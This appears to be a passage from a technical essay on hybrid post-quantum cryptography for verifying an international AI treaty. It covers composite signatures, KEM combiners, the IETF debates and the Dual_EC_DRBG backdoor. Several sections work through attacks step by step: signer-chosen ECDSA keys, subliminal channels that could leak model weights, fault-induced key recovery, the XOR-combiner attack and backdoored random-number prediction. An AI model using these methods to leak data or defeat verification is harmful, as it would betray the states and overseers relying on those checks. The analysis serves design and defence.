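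The hash function $H$ is a weak point for long-lived records. Each pair of algorithms uses a single hash function, often SHA-512, to shorten the record before both algorithms sign. A prover who could find a collision in $H$ would get one composite signature valid for two records, however strong the two signature algorithms were. States that want their signatures to survive the failure of a hash function would have to sign twice, with a different hash function each time.

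| Form | Unforgeable if | Strongly unforgeable if | What happens after stripping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side by side | Either scheme is | Both are | The remaining signature is valid for the record |
| Nested | Either scheme is | The outer one is | The inner signature is valid for the record |
| Composite ML-DSA | Either scheme is, and $H$ is collision resistant | Both are, and $H$ is collision resistant | The remaining signature is not valid for the record itself |
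| Fused | Either scheme is | Either is, in suitable designs | The remaining part is not a valid signature |

The IETF's steering group (IESG) approved the specification on 22 April 2026 as a Proposed Standard, the entry level of the IETF standards track. The IESG's *Protocol Action* (2026) recommends it where ordinary unforgeability is acceptable, which is consistent with the table. *Two Signatures, One Certificate* (Ishikiriyama, 2026) reported on 25 November that the IETF had published it as RFC 10073. Apple has committed to composite algorithms for signed and encrypted email, according to *Apple MTC Policy Raises the Bar for Post-Quantum PKI* (Ivezic, 2026).

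The IETF's *Composite ML-DSA for use in X.509 Public Key Infrastructure* lists 18 pairs of signature algorithms. Many participants wanted fewer, but every pair had supporters. Each pair combines ML-DSA with an algorithm that a large quantum computer would break, so once such a computer exists, only ML-DSA would protect the records.

### Sizes

SLH-DSA, NIST's hash-based signature standard, would be a more durable component of a hybrid, but its signatures are large. The "s" in the names below marks the versions with smaller signatures and slower signing.

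| Algorithm | Public key (bytes) | Signature (bytes) |
|---|---|---|
| Ed25519 | 32 | 64 |
| ECDSA P-384 | 97 | 96 |
| ML-DSA-44 | 1,312 | 2,420 |
| ML-DSA-87 | 2,592 | 4,627 |
| SLH-DSA-128s | 32 | 7,856 |
| SLH-DSA-256s | 64 | 29,792 |
| ML-DSA-44 with Ed25519 | 1,344 | 2,484 |
| ML-DSA-87 with ECDSA P-384 | 2,689 | 4,723 |
| ML-DSA-87 with SLH-DSA-256s | 2,656 | 34,419 |

The figures for pairs are sums of the two sizes and exclude the few bytes that file formats add. For a system that can already handle ML-DSA, an elliptic-curve signature adds only 2% to 3% to the size.

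Signature size matters most where messages have to be short. Ivezic (2026), in *Cloudflare Adds Post-Quantum DNSSEC to 1.1.1.1 Resolver*, notes that 2,420-byte signatures already strain the system that looks up internet addresses. Certificates can be larger. In 2017 tests by Bindel, Herath and colleagues, all the software handled certificates of up to about 10 kilobytes, and some handled 80 kilobytes.

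A treaty archive has even more room for signatures. If chips signed each of a million segments separately with both ML-DSA-87 and SLH-DSA-256s, the signatures would take up about 34 gigabytes, which is small compared with terabytes of training records. Signing only Merkle tree roots would reduce this to almost nothing.

### The break of Rainbow

The main reason to pair a new signature scheme with an old one is that new schemes often fail. Rainbow, published in 2005, was one of three signature finalists in NIST's post-quantum competition. Its public key is a set of quadratic equations in many variables, and a signature is a solution to them. Such equations are hard to solve in general, but the key's owner knows a hidden structure that makes these easy to solve.

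In February 2022, Ward Beullens published a faster way to find that structure. His attack recovered the private key for a parameter set at the lowest security level in an average of 53 hours on an ordinary laptop. Larger parameters would have resisted the attack longer but made Rainbow much less efficient, and NIST did not standardize the scheme.

A state that had signed its records with Rainbow alone would have had to assume that anyone could forge them. An ECDSA signature beside each one would have kept the records as trustworthy as before. Such breaks are not rare. *Hybrid Signature Spectrums* cites a count by Daniel J. Bernstein, who found that by the end of 2023 attacks had broken 36% of the encryption and signature schemes that NIST selected for the second round of its competition. In July 2026, an AI model's attack weakened HAWK, a candidate in a later NIST process.

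However, the old scheme has to be sound, and the December 2026 disclosures cast doubt on 256-bit elliptic curves, the kind that Ed25519 uses. For records that must last decades, ML-DSA with SLH-DSA looks like the better pair. Hash-based signatures like SLH-DSA go back to the 1970s, and a quantum computer would not break them. Composite ML-DSA doesn't include this pair, so the states would have to define the pair's labels and key rules themselves.

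### When the signer cheats

Unforgeability does not help when the key's owner cheats. A government that signs its own declarations usually generates its own key, and with ECDSA it can choose a key that makes one signature valid for two different declarations.

To sign a message with hash value $e$, the owner of the private key $d$ picks a random number $k$. The number $r$ is the horizontal coordinate of the point $kP$, and

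$$s = \frac{e + rd}{k} \pmod n$$

The verifier checks only the horizontal coordinate, which is the same for $kP$ and $-kP$. A cheating government writes both declarations first, with hash values $e_1$ and $e_2$. It then picks $k$ and chooses its private key to be

$$d = -\frac{e_1 + e_2}{2r} \pmod n$$

Signing the first declaration with $k$ and the second with $-k$ now gives the same $s$. In the toy group with 11 elements, take $e_1 = 3$, $e_2 = 6$ and $k = 2$, and suppose $r = 4$. Then $d = 3$, and both $(3+12)/2$ and $(6+12)/(-2)$ equal 2 modulo 11. The signature $(4, 2)$ is valid for both declarations, so the government can later produce whichever one suits it.

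This is not a forgery, since the key's owner may sign any message. The trick works only if the owner knows both texts before the key exists. The verifier can prevent it by waiting until the key is registered, then supplying a fresh random number that the declaration must contain. Keys that a chip generates internally are also safe if the prover cannot influence them.

Cremers, Düzlü and colleagues (2021), in *BUFFing signature schemes beyond unforgeability and the case of post-quantum signatures*, study protections of this kind. Three properties matter most:

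- **Message binding:** nobody can make a key and a signature that fit two messages.
- **Exclusive ownership:** nobody can find a second public key under which an existing signature is also valid.
- **Non-resignability:** someone who sees a signature but not the message cannot sign that message under another key.

In 2015, Andrew Ayer found that the lack of exclusive ownership created a vulnerability in a draft of the protocol Let's Encrypt uses to issue website certificates. A site's owner proved control of the site by publishing a signature. Ayer showed that an attacker could construct an RSA key under which the owner's published signature was also valid for the attacker's own request, and so obtain a certificate for a site he didn't control. The designers changed the protocol before the service opened to the public.

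The BUFF transform, the general remedy from Cremers and colleagues, requires one extra hash. The signer computes $h = H(m, pk)$ from the message and the public key, signs $h$, and attaches $h$ to the signature. A different message or key would give a different $h$. Later work showed that the original definition of non-resignability was essentially impossible to meet, so that guarantee now uses weaker definitions.

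Cremers and colleagues found that many of the post-quantum candidates lacked some of these properties. ML-DSA has them because it hashes the public key with the message and includes a hash in the signature, much as the transform does. SLH-DSA also hashes the public key with the message. Falcon did not have all of them, and its designers announced in 2022 that they would add the transform. ECDSA lacks both message binding and exclusive ownership. Ed25519 has message binding only if the verifier rejects certain degenerate public keys, such as the curve's zero element, for which one signature is valid for every message.

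Combining two schemes that both lack message binding does not create it, because the signer can prepare both keys for the same two declarations. If either scheme has it, a side-by-side pair does too, because both signatures would have to be valid for both messages. A side-by-side pair has exclusive ownership, however, only if both schemes do. With ECDSA and ML-DSA, an attacker can keep the ML-DSA key and compute another ECDSA public key under which the old signature is valid, which gives a different pair of keys for the same pair of signatures.

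The ban on reusing component keys helps here too, because the register would reject a second entry with the same ML-DSA key. Applying the BUFF transform to the whole pair, with both public keys in the hash, would solve the problem without relying on the register.

### Simmons and the subliminal channel

A dishonest signing device can also use valid signatures to smuggle out information. Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia National Laboratories, discovered this while working on arms control. Simmons (1998) recounts in *The history of subliminal channels* that in 1978 the United States was considering a protocol that would let the Soviet Union count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. The Soviet Union needed signed messages that it could verify and the United States could not forge.

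The United States could read each message and confirm that it contained only the permitted facts. But if several valid signatures exist for one message, the device's choice among them can carry a hidden message. Simmons called this a **subliminal channel**. Ten hidden bits are enough to identify one of 1,000 silos.

It is less clear how serious the danger was at the time. ScienceBlogs' *revisited the mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (2018) reports that the NSA thought the channel would have been easy to prevent in practice. It also mentions a reader, apparently familiar with Cold War missiles, who doubts Simmons's account of the background.

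In ECDSA, the hidden message can take the place of the random number $k$. A recipient who knows the private key solves the signing equation for it:

$$k = \frac{e + rd}{s} \pmod n$$

With the toy values $e = 3$, $r = 4$, $d = 3$ and $s = 2$, this recovers $k = 2$. If the device encrypts the message first, $k$ looks random to everyone else. A recipient without the private key can still get a few bits per signature. The device keeps signing with new random numbers until a keyed hash of the signature begins with the desired bits, which takes about 1,000 attempts for ten bits. This method works with any randomized signature scheme.

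In an AI treaty, the prover has reason to worry about this if its chips come from the verifier's country. An ECDSA signature on a 256-bit curve can hide 32 bytes, enough for a secret key, and a million signatures can hide 32 megabytes. A hybrid can protect the verifier against forgery, but a second randomized signature also adds a second channel for leaking the prover's data, and with ML-DSA that channel is much wider. Most of an ML-DSA signature is a list of numbers that the signer computes by adding a random mask to a value that depends on the private key. Someone who knows that key can subtract the value and read the mask, which in ML-DSA-44 has room for about 2,300 bytes. A million signatures could then carry over 2 gigabytes, which might include much of the prover's code or a compressed part of its weights.

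**Deterministic signing** is a partial solution in which the device derives its random-looking values from the private key and the record, so an honest device always produces the same signature for the same record. Ed25519 works this way, and ECDSA, ML-DSA and SLH-DSA have deterministic versions. Deterministic signing also protects against a faulty random number generator. In ECDSA, signing two different records with the same $k$ reveals the private key.

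But someone with only the public key cannot tell whether a device followed the rule. The prover would need a second device from another manufacturer, with the same private key, and would release a signature only if both devices agreed. This creates a second copy of the key that must be guarded, and a treaty verifier may not want the prover to have a say in where that copy is kept.

Deterministic signing also makes some physical attacks easier. An Ed25519 signature contains a number $S = k + hd$, where $h$ is a hash that covers the message and $d$ is the private key. Suppose the prover has the chip sign the same record twice and disturbs the voltage the second time, so that the chip computes a wrong value $h'$. Since $k$ is the same in both signatures,

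$$d = \frac{S - S'}{h - h'} \pmod n$$

The prover now has the chip's private key. Fresh randomness would have prevented this, and NIST's ML-DSA standard makes randomized signing the default for reasons like this. The verifier therefore has reason to want randomness in the chip, and the prover has reason to oppose it.

For elliptic-curve schemes, the two sides can choose the random number together. The chip picks $k_1$ and sends the point $k_1P$ to a device that the prover trusts. That device replies with a random $k_2$, and the chip must sign with $k_1 + k_2$. The device can check without the private key that the signature uses the point $k_1P + k_2P$. Neither side controls the sum, so the chip can send hidden bits only by refusing to complete some signatures. Some Bitcoin hardware wallets use such a protocol to keep a malicious wallet from leaking its owner's keys. This is harder with ML-DSA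 because an honest signer has to discard many of its attempts, for reasons that depend on the private key and that an outside device cannot check.

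## Hybrid key exchange

In the training-run check, the encrypted link to the trusted data center needs long-lasting protection sooner than the signatures do. If a signature algorithm weakens, the states can re-sign their old records with a new one. Re-encrypting an old message would not protect it, because an eavesdropper may already have stored the weakly encrypted copy.

Suppose the link relies on X25519, an elliptic-curve key exchange common on the web, from 2027 until the states replace it in 2030. If an eavesdropper records the traffic and breaks X25519 in 2035, they can read what was sent in those three years despite the upgrade. With a hybrid key exchange, which mixes the keys from two components, the eavesdropper would have to break both.

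### What would still be secret in 2047

The damage depends on how quickly the records lose their value. This is a rough estimate:

| Data sent to the trusted center | Sensitive after 20 years? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of a civilian model | Probably not | Newer models overtake it |
| Training code and methods | Mostly not | Competitors find them independently |
| Personal or classified training data | Yes | The people and sources may still be alive |
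| Tests of dangerous abilities, such as help with making a pathogen | Yes | The instructions still work |
| Layout and security of a data center | Often | Buildings last for decades |
| The verifier's reasons for doubting a record | Often | They can reveal intelligence sources |

The secrets that stay sensitive longest are often in the smallest files, such as test results and floor plans, which fit on a memory stick. A checkpoint of a trillion-parameter model takes about two terabytes, so an eavesdropper might not keep many of them.

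A stolen key can also make old traffic readable, without any progress in mathematics. If the center used one key pair for ten years, a thief who copied the private key could read ten years of recorded traffic. TLS 1.3, the current version of the web's security protocol, normally avoids this by making fresh keys for every connection and deleting them afterwards. The center could do the same for every delivery.

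### Why XOR is not enough

The simplest combiner runs two KEMs side by side and XORs the two keys. Giacon, Heuer and Poettering proved in *KEM Combiners* (2018) that this is secure against an attacker who only listens, as long as one of the KEMs is. Like message splitting, it fails against a chosen-ciphertext attack, in which the attacker sends the center altered ciphertexts and learns the resulting keys. The usual security definition assumes the attacker learns these keys because a real center might leak them through a log file or an error message.

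Say the prover has sent the ciphertexts $(c_1^*, c_2^*)$, which carry the keys $k_1^*$ and $k_2^*$. The session key is $k_1^* \oplus k_2^*$. The attacker takes any other pair $(c_1, c_2)$, with keys $k_1$ and $k_2$, and submits three combinations:

1. For $(c_1^*, c_2)$ the center returns $k_1^* \oplus k_2$.
2. For $(c_1, c_2^*)$ it returns $k_1 \oplus k_2^*$.
3. For $(c_1, c_2)$ it returns $k_1 \oplus k_2$.

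None of these is the original pair, so the rules of the game allow all three. In the XOR of the answers, $k_1$ and $k_2$ each appear twice and cancel:

$$(k_1^* \oplus k_2) \oplus (k_1 \oplus k_2^*) \oplus (k_1 \oplus k_2) = k_1^* \oplus k_2^*$$

With four-bit keys, let $k_1^* = 1010$, $k_2^* = 0111$, $k_1 = 0011$ and $k_2 = 1100$. The answers are 0110, 0100 and 1111, and their XOR, 1101, is the session key.

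The attacker does not need to know $k_1$ or $k_2$, so the second pair can come from any other recorded message. An attacker who generates the second pair himself knows both keys and needs only the first two answers. Bindel, Brendel and colleagues (2018), in *Hybrid Key Encapsulation Mechanisms and Authenticated Key Exchange*, describe this shorter version and note that it works even if both KEMs resist chosen-ciphertext attacks on their own.

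If one KEM in a hybrid is insecure, an attacker can sometimes recover a session key with a single decapsulation query. Giacon et al. construct a useless KEM that has two possible ciphertexts, 0 and 1, and always produces the same key. The attacker changes the 0 in the target ciphertext to a 1, submits the result as a new ciphertext, and receives the target's session key.

### Hashing the ciphertexts

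The repair is to make the session key depend on the ciphertexts as well:

$$K = H(k_1, k_2, c_1, c_2)$$

The first of the three queries now returns $H(k_1^*, k_2, c_1^*, c_2)$. If $H$ behaves like a random function, this value has no useful relation to the target key $H(k_1^*, k_2^*, c_1^*, c_2^*)$, so nothing cancels. To compute the target key directly, the attacker would need both $k_1^*$ and $k_2^*$, and one of them is still secret if either KEM is secure.

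Giacon and colleagues identify the property that the mixing function needs. Its output must look random whenever at least one of the input keys is random, even if the attacker chooses all the others. They call such a function a split-key pseudorandom function, and prove that with one an attacker's advantage against the combination is at most

$$2 \times (\text{advantage against the sound KEM} + \text{advantage against the mixing function})$$

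An ordinary pseudorandom function $F$ is not always good enough. For example, XORing the keys first and computing $F(k_1 \oplus k_2,\; c_1 \,\|\, c_2)$ can be insecure, even though the input includes both ciphertexts. The counterexample uses a bad KEM whose ciphertexts 0 and 1 give keys that differ only in the first bit, and an $F$ that starts by flipping that KEM's ciphertext bit if the first bit of its own key is 1. Changing the ciphertext from 0 to 1 also changes the first bit of the key, so the two changes cancel and the altered message has the same session key as the original. This $F$ is still a pseudorandom function, because the definition requires only that it look random under one fixed random key.

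Several constructions avoid the problem, with different assumptions:

| Session key | What the mixing step must satisfy |
|---|---|
| $H(k_1, k_2, c_1, c_2)$ | $H$ behaves like a random function |
| $F(k_1, c_1 \,\|\, c_2) \oplus F(k_2, c_1 \,\|\, c_2)$ | $F$ is pseudorandom |
| $k_1 \oplus k_2$, with an authentication tag on the ciphertexts | Nobody can forge a tag, even after choosing one of its two keys |

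The last construction comes from Bindel and colleagues. Each KEM supplies a longer key, and the sender uses one part of each key for the XOR and the other to compute a tag over both ciphertexts. The center rejects any pair with a wrong tag, so it never answers the mixed queries. Some tags of this kind are unforgeable even with unlimited computing power, so the combiner adds no new assumption. This is useful for an archive because every session shares the hash function $H$ in the first row. If $H$ turned out to be insecure, two secure KEMs would not help.

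Bindel and her co-authors again distinguish attackers by when they get a quantum computer, and use an artificial KEM to show why the timing matters. Its public key includes a password encrypted with a classical algorithm, and its decryption routine gives the private key to anyone who submits the password. Someone who records the traffic and breaks the classical algorithm in 2040 learns the password too late to use it, while someone with a quantum computer today gets the private key at once. For the same reason, the signatures that authenticate a key exchange need to resist forgery only while the connection is being set up.

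### X25519MLKEM768 in TLS

The most common hybrid on the web is X25519MLKEM768, which Kwiatkowski, Kampanakis and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Quantum Traditional (PQ/T) Hybrid Key Agreement Mechanisms for TLS 1.3*, specify. X25519 is a form of Diffie–Hellman key exchange. The browser picks a secret number $a$ and sends the point $aP$, the server picks $b$ and sends $bP$, and both can compute $abP$. The hybrid runs this exchange and ML-KEM in the same two messages:

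1. The browser sends a fresh ML-KEM public key of 1,184 bytes and an X25519 point of 32 bytes.
2. The server checks the ML-KEM key, uses it to produce a 32-byte secret, and returns the 1,088-byte ciphertext with its own X25519 point.
3. Both sides put the ML-KEM secret and the X25519 secret one after the other, which gives 64 bytes.
4. TLS feeds the 64 bytes into its key derivation and mixes in a hash of the messages so far.

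Step 3 leaves out the ciphertexts, but the record of messages used in step 4 includes them, so the final keys still depend on them. A protocol that copied the first three steps but had no such record would lose this protection. Kwiatkowski and colleagues warn against assuming that the method is secure elsewhere.

They define two other pairs for users who need US-approved curves:

| Key exchange | Browser sends (bytes) | Server sends (bytes) | Combined secret (bytes) |
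|---|---|---|---|
| ML-KEM-768 alone | 1,184 | 1,088 | 32 |
| X25519MLKEM768 | 1,216 | 1,120 | 64 |
| SecP256r1MLKEM768 | 1,249 | 1,153 | 64 |
| SecP384r1MLKEM1024 | 1,665 | 1,665 | 80 |

The order of the secrets follows from US standards and certification rules. NIST's key-derivation standard, SP 800-56C, accepts two secrets if the first comes from an approved scheme, and US rules also require a certified implementation of that scheme. X25519MLKEM768 puts the ML-KEM secret first, so only its ML-KEM code needs a certificate. The other two put the elliptic-curve secret first, because certified code for the approved curves should remain easier to find than certified ML-KEM code for some years. Since the second algorithm in a treaty's pair doesn't need a certificate, it could come from another state, as with signatures.

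### X-Wing

X-Wing joins the same two algorithms in a KEM that any protocol can use, including one without a TLS record of the messages. Connolly, Schwabe and Westerbaan (2026), in *X-Wing*, derive the session key with one hash:

$$K = \text{SHA3-256}(k_M \,\|\, k_X \,\|\, c_X \,\|\, p_X \,\|\, \text{label})$$

Here $k_M$ and $k_X$ are the ML-KEM and X25519 secrets, $c_X$ is the sender's X25519 point, and $p_X$ is the receiver's. The public key is 1,216 bytes long, the ciphertext 1,120 and the session key 32. The private key is a 32-byte random seed, which software expands into the private keys for both algorithms.

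The formula includes the X25519 ciphertext but not the ML-KEM ciphertext, which seems to ignore the lesson of the XOR attack. ML-KEM can do without it because of its **Fujisaki–Okamoto transform**, a standard way to make encryption resist altered ciphertexts. In outline:

1. The sender picks a random value $m$ and hashes it with the public key. One part of the result is the secret $k_M$, and the other supplies all the randomness for encrypting $m$.
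2. The receiver decrypts the ciphertext to get $m$, repeats the sender's hash and encryption, and compares the result with the ciphertext that arrived.
3. If they differ, the receiver uses an unrelated key, which depends on a private value and the ciphertext.

In ML-KEM, each $m$ has only one valid ciphertext, and a different $m$ gives a different secret $k_M$ unless the hash function has a collision. An attacker who changes the ML-KEM ciphertext therefore also changes $k_M$ and the input to SHA3-256. This holds even if someone solves the underlying lattice problem, because it depends only on hashing.

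X25519 has no such check. For example, implementations ignore one bit of the incoming point, so two different ciphertexts can give the same secret. The hash must therefore include $c_X$.

Leaving the ML-KEM ciphertext out of the hash saves time because the remaining 134 bytes fit in one SHA3-256 block, while including it would require nine. Connolly and colleagues caution that this omission is not known to be safe for KEMs other than ML-KEM, and it would make the combiner insecure for the artificial KEM with two ciphertexts and one key. Treaty states that want to choose their own components should hash every ciphertext, even though this takes slightly longer.

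X-Wing combines X25519 with ML-KEM-768. Barbosa, Connolly and colleagues (2024), in *X-Wing*, show that it resists chosen-ciphertext attacks by ordinary computers if a standard assumption about X25519 holds, and such attacks by quantum computers if ML-KEM-768 resists them. Both results also assume that SHA-3 is secure.

The owner of a specially prepared ML-KEM private key can make one session key match two different ciphertexts or public keys, much like the trick with ECDSA keys that fit two declarations. Connolly and colleagues write that X-Wing also prevents this, even for a dishonest owner, but only if the owner stores and passes on the original seed. Software that accepts expanded private keys loses the guarantee.

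### Standards and use

The standards for hybrid key exchange are now mostly complete. NIST's general guidance on KEMs, SP 800-227, published in September 2025, covers hybrids and the approved ways to combine their keys. The IETF published a framework for hybrids in TLS 1.3 in July 2026 and the three specific pairs in August, of which it recommends only X25519MLKEM768 for general use. X-Wing is still a draft, although Apple, Google and Cloudflare have put it in their cryptographic libraries. For designers who want other components, *Hybrid PQ/T Key Encapsulation Mechanisms* (Connolly, Barnes and Grubbs, 2025), also a draft, gives general constructions that are secure if either component is.

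Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large part of the web, reported in October 2025 that more than half of the human-initiated traffic it received used post-quantum key exchange, nearly all of it hybrid. Browsers and servers enabled it through ordinary updates, so most users probably didn't notice.

### What happened to SIKE

Google began testing hybrids in 2016, when an experimental version of Chrome combined an elliptic curve with a lattice scheme called NewHope. In 2019 it ran a larger trial with Cloudflare, in which some connections used X25519 with another lattice scheme and others used X25519 with SIKE.

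SIKE relied on isogenies, which are maps between elliptic curves. Each party takes a secret route through a huge network of curves and publishes the curve where it ends. Working out the route from its first and last curves appears to be hard, even for a quantum computer. SIKE was attractive because its public keys were small, at only 330 bytes for the lowest security level. The method dated from 2011, and in early July 2022 NIST kept SIKE in its competition for further study.

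Less than four weeks later, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru released an attack. SIKE had each party publish some extra points so that both could arrive at the same curve. Castryck and Decru used those points and a theorem from 1997 to reconstruct the secret route. Their program recovered a private key at the lowest security level in about an hour on one core of an ordinary processor, and other researchers soon made the attack much faster.

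Anyone who had recorded the SIKE connections in 2019 could now compute half of each session's key material. The other half came from X25519, so the web pages stayed secret. If the trial had used SIKE alone, every recorded session would have become readable that summer. But the trial's purpose was to protect against quantum computers, and the recordings are now as exposed to a future one as if the connections had used X25519 alone.

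The December 2026 disclosures may be an example of the opposite case. If curves of X25519's size are as weak as Valsorda suspects, anyone who knows the attack may be able to read recorded sessions protected only by X25519, including those from the SIKE trial. ML-KEM would still protect sessions that used X25519MLKEM768.

### Why governments disagree

The NSA does not require hybrids. Its rules for US national security systems, CNSA 2.0, prescribe ML-KEM-1024, which the agency says it trusts on its own. The agency objects that a second component makes products more complex, gives them more ways to be incompatible, and forces users to migrate again when they drop the classical half. But it allows hybrids where a protocol or the available products require them.

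The French and German agencies give more weight to how young the post-quantum algorithms are. In position papers of 2022 and 2023, France's ANSSI asked for hybrids during the transition and expected to accept most post-quantum algorithms alone only after about 2030. It made an exception for hash-based signatures, whose security is well understood. Germany's BSI recommends combining post-quantum key exchange with a classical method, partly because programmers have less experience protecting the new algorithms against leaks through timing or power use. It has also long favored Classic McEliece and FrodoKEM, a lattice scheme without the extra algebraic structure that the November 2026 attack exploits.

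Britain's NCSC accepts hybrids as an interim measure and advises users who choose one to make it easy to move later to post-quantum algorithms alone. It argues that once large quantum computers exist, the classical half will add overhead but no security.

The argument about complexity depends on the kind of bug. A hybrid adds code, which means more chances for a bug that lets an attacker take over the whole machine. But if a bug only leaks the ML-KEM secret, the X25519 half still protects the session. Daniel J. Bernstein made the second point in *WG Last Call* (2026), a message to the IETF's TLS working group. He argued that switching to post-quantum algorithms alone discards protection users already have, and cited his own work on bugs in ML-DSA software, including programs that exploit some of them.

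Overhead is a weaker argument. *NSA voting on TLS encryption at the IETF TLS WG* (Lee, 2026) reports that the hybrid takes 32 extra bytes and less than a millisecond of computing time. The byte count agrees with the table of sizes, where X25519 adds 32 bytes in each direction, or about 3%.

For a treaty link, the NCSC is right about the long run, which is a reason to pair ML-KEM with a different scheme. Classic McEliece would suit the trusted center well. Its public keys range from about 260 kilobytes to more than a megabyte, which is awkward for a web page but trivial for a center that delivers one key to one state, and its ciphertexts are only about 100 to 200 bytes long. The August 2026 results on McEliece are a reason to keep monitoring it. Adding X25519 as a third component would add 32 bytes in each direction.

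Unlike a browser and a server, the prover and the center could also exchange a random key by courier and hash it together with the other secrets. An eavesdropper would then learn nothing from breaking every public-key algorithm on the link, as long as nobody had copied the courier's key.

### ML-KEM alone at the IETF

The IETF has had the same disagreement for more than a year, over whether to publish an option for using ML-KEM without a classical key exchange. Connolly (2026) specifies that option in *ML-KEM Post-Quantum Key Agreement for TLS 1.3*. She does not dispute the case for hybrids, and cites formal analyses showing that they stay secure if one component fails.

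Supporters wanted a stable text, and standards bodies for mobile networks and Wi-Fi had also asked for something to refer to. Dukhovni (2026), in *NSA voting on TLS encryption at the IETF TLS WG*, pointed out that the document explains how to use ML-KEM alone for those who choose to, and that the official registry would not list this option as recommended.

Opponents doubted that readers would notice the distinction. According to *Pure ML-KEM for TLS 1.3 Reaches IETF Last Call* (Ivezic, 2026), the cryptographer Tanja Lange argued that people will treat any published IETF document as an endorsement. Nadim Kobeissi objected to losing the protection of a second component. Bernstein appealed repeatedly and accused the NSA of using the process to weaken cryptography. None of the objectors claimed that ML-KEM is broken today.

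In the IETF, the chairs of a working group decide whether there is rough consensus instead of holding a vote, which leaves room for dispute about how they weigh the comments. The first call for comments on publication ended in December 2025 without consensus. After the third, in July 2026, co-chair Joseph Salowey declared consensus, putting support at "roughly 7/10" among established participants and people with demonstrated expertise. A European Commission official asked for the numbers and method behind this judgment, and Salowey replied that the chairs would release no further analysis. Ivezic finds the outcome defensible but faults the chairs for introducing a figure that nobody else can reproduce.

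The IESG's *Last Call* (2026) opened the document to comments from the whole IETF on 30 July, as an Informational text, not a standard. By October the IESG had approved it, and it was waiting for final editing. The registry will mark standalone ML-KEM with an N, which means the IETF has made no statement about its suitability. For encrypted email in the OpenPGP format, however, the IETF allows lattice encryption only in hybrids.

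Treaty negotiators could expect a similar argument, with higher stakes, if one state proposed ML-KEM alone. Adding a second component is an easy way to avoid that argument, because a state that distrusts lattice-based cryptography would not have to prove its suspicion or withdraw it.

One objection, from Jacob Appelbaum, led Connolly to add a warning to the text. Appelbaum observed that ML-KEM takes the value $m$ from the sender's random number generator and reveals it exactly to whoever holds the private key. If the generator is weak, that value may help the recipient predict its other outputs. Kwiatkowski and colleagues give a similar warning for hybrids. When both components use the same bad generator, an attacker who learns its state through one can also defeat the other.

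## Random numbers and the Dual_EC_DRBG backdoor

A bad random number generator can defeat both halves of a hybrid key exchange. In the training-run check, it can also defeat the spot checks. If the prover has faked 1% of its segments, opening 300 at random finds at least one fake about 95% of the time, and opening 459 raises that to 99%. These odds barely depend on the length of the run, but they fall sharply when a smaller share of segments is faked. With 0.1% faked, 300 openings find a fake only 26% of the time, and a 95% chance takes about 3,000.

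A prover who can predict which segments the verifier will pick can always avoid being caught, and even a rough prediction can be enough. Suppose the verifier's software seeds its random number generator with the clock time in whole seconds, and the treaty fixes the hour of the draw in advance. The prover can run the same software for all 3,600 seconds of that hour. If there are a million segments, the resulting lists together cover only about two thirds of them, so the prover can safely fake any of the other 340,000.

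### How the backdoor works

Most software feeds a short random seed to a pseudorandom generator, which keeps a secret internal state. At each step, the generator computes an output and a new state from the old one. Anyone who learns the state can compute every later output.

Dual_EC_DRBG, which NIST standardized in 2006, does this with two public points, $P$ and $Q$, on an elliptic curve. (DRBG stands for deterministic random bit generator.) If $s$ is the current state and $x(R)$ is the horizontal coordinate of a point $R$, then

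$$\text{output} = x(sQ), \qquad \text{next state} = x(sP)$$

On a 256-bit curve, the generator drops the first 16 bits of each output and releases the other 30 bytes. Working back from $sQ$ to $s$ would mean solving a discrete logarithm, so the state looks safe. But some number $d$ always exists with $P = dQ$, and someone who knows it can avoid the discrete logarithm:

1. The attacker sees one output and tries all $2^{16}$ values for the missing bits. About half of them give the coordinate of a point on the curve.
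2. For each such coordinate, the attacker computes the point $R$ from the curve's equation. There are two possibilities, $R$ and $-R$, but both lead to the same result.
3. The attacker multiplies $R$ by $d$. If $R$ is the right point, then $dR = dsQ = sP$, and its horizontal coordinate is the next state.
4. The attacker uses each candidate state to predict the next output, and keeps the one that matches.

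A toy curve with 13 elements shows the third step. The horizontal coordinates of $Q, 2Q, \ldots, 6Q$ are 2, 5, 8, 10, 3 and 7, and those of $7Q$ to $12Q$ repeat them in reverse order. Let $d = 4$, so $P = 4Q$, and let the state be 3. The generator outputs $x(3Q) = 8$ and moves to the state $x(3P) = x(12Q) = 2$. An attacker who sees the 8 takes either point with that coordinate, $3Q$ or $10Q$, and multiplies it by 4. The result is $12Q$ or $40Q = Q$, since $13Q$ is zero. Both have the coordinate 2, so the attacker knows the new state and can predict the next output, $x(2Q) = 5$.

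Microsoft researchers Shumow and Ferguson presented this attack in August 2007 in *On the Possibility of a Back Door*. They replaced $Q$ with a point for which they knew $d$, and in every experiment 32 bytes of output were enough to identify the state. They stressed that they were not accusing NIST of planting a back door. Nobody had explained where $Q$ came from, so they could not tell whether its designer knew $d$.

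The designer could easily have obtained $d$ by picking a random number $e$, publishing $Q = eP$ and computing $d$ from $e$ with a single division. For everyone else, finding $d$ is as hard as breaking the curve.

Real protocols often reveal enough output for the attack. A TLS server sends some random numbers unencrypted and uses others to make its secret keys. In *Dual EC*, Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015) summarize tests in which they and other researchers put their own points into several TLS libraries. With 16 processors, breaking a connection took under three seconds for one version of RSA Security's BSAFE library and about an hour for another.

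The training-run check would be just as vulnerable. When the prover opens a commitment, it reveals the 32-byte number $r$. If that number came directly from Dual_EC_DRBG, a verifier who knew $d$ could compute every number the prover's generator produced afterwards, including the $r$ for later segments and any keys.

### How it became a standard

Kelsey, a NIST cryptographer and co-author of the standard, acknowledged in *800-90 and Dual EC DRBG* in December 2013 that the NSA had designed the generator and supplied both points. He had asked about $Q$ nine years earlier. Bernstein and colleagues reproduce the October 2004 reply from Don Johnson, who had presented the generator at a NIST workshop. Johnson wrote that $Q$ was in essence the public key for some random private key. Anyone who knows that private key can use the back door. Johnson added that $Q$ could have been generated in a more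 open way, but that the NSA had "kyboshed" the idea and he was not allowed to discuss it publicly.

Ferguson reported the attack to the standards committee in 2005. The NSA answered that it had generated the points in a secure, classified way and that some devices already used them. According to Kelsey, the threat did not seem real to the committee. It kept the NSA's points but allowed users to generate their own. As far as NIST knew, nobody did. Bernstein and colleagues point out that one likely reason is that a product could be certified only if it used the points in the standard.

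By then the generator was also an international standard. ISO, the international standards organization, had been drafting its own standard without Dual_EC_DRBG. The United States objected to the whole draft and sent a 153-page replacement, and in 2005 ISO published a standard that included the generator. Academic critics then showed that the generator's output was measurably biased. It was also thousands of times slower than the alternatives, but NIST kept it.
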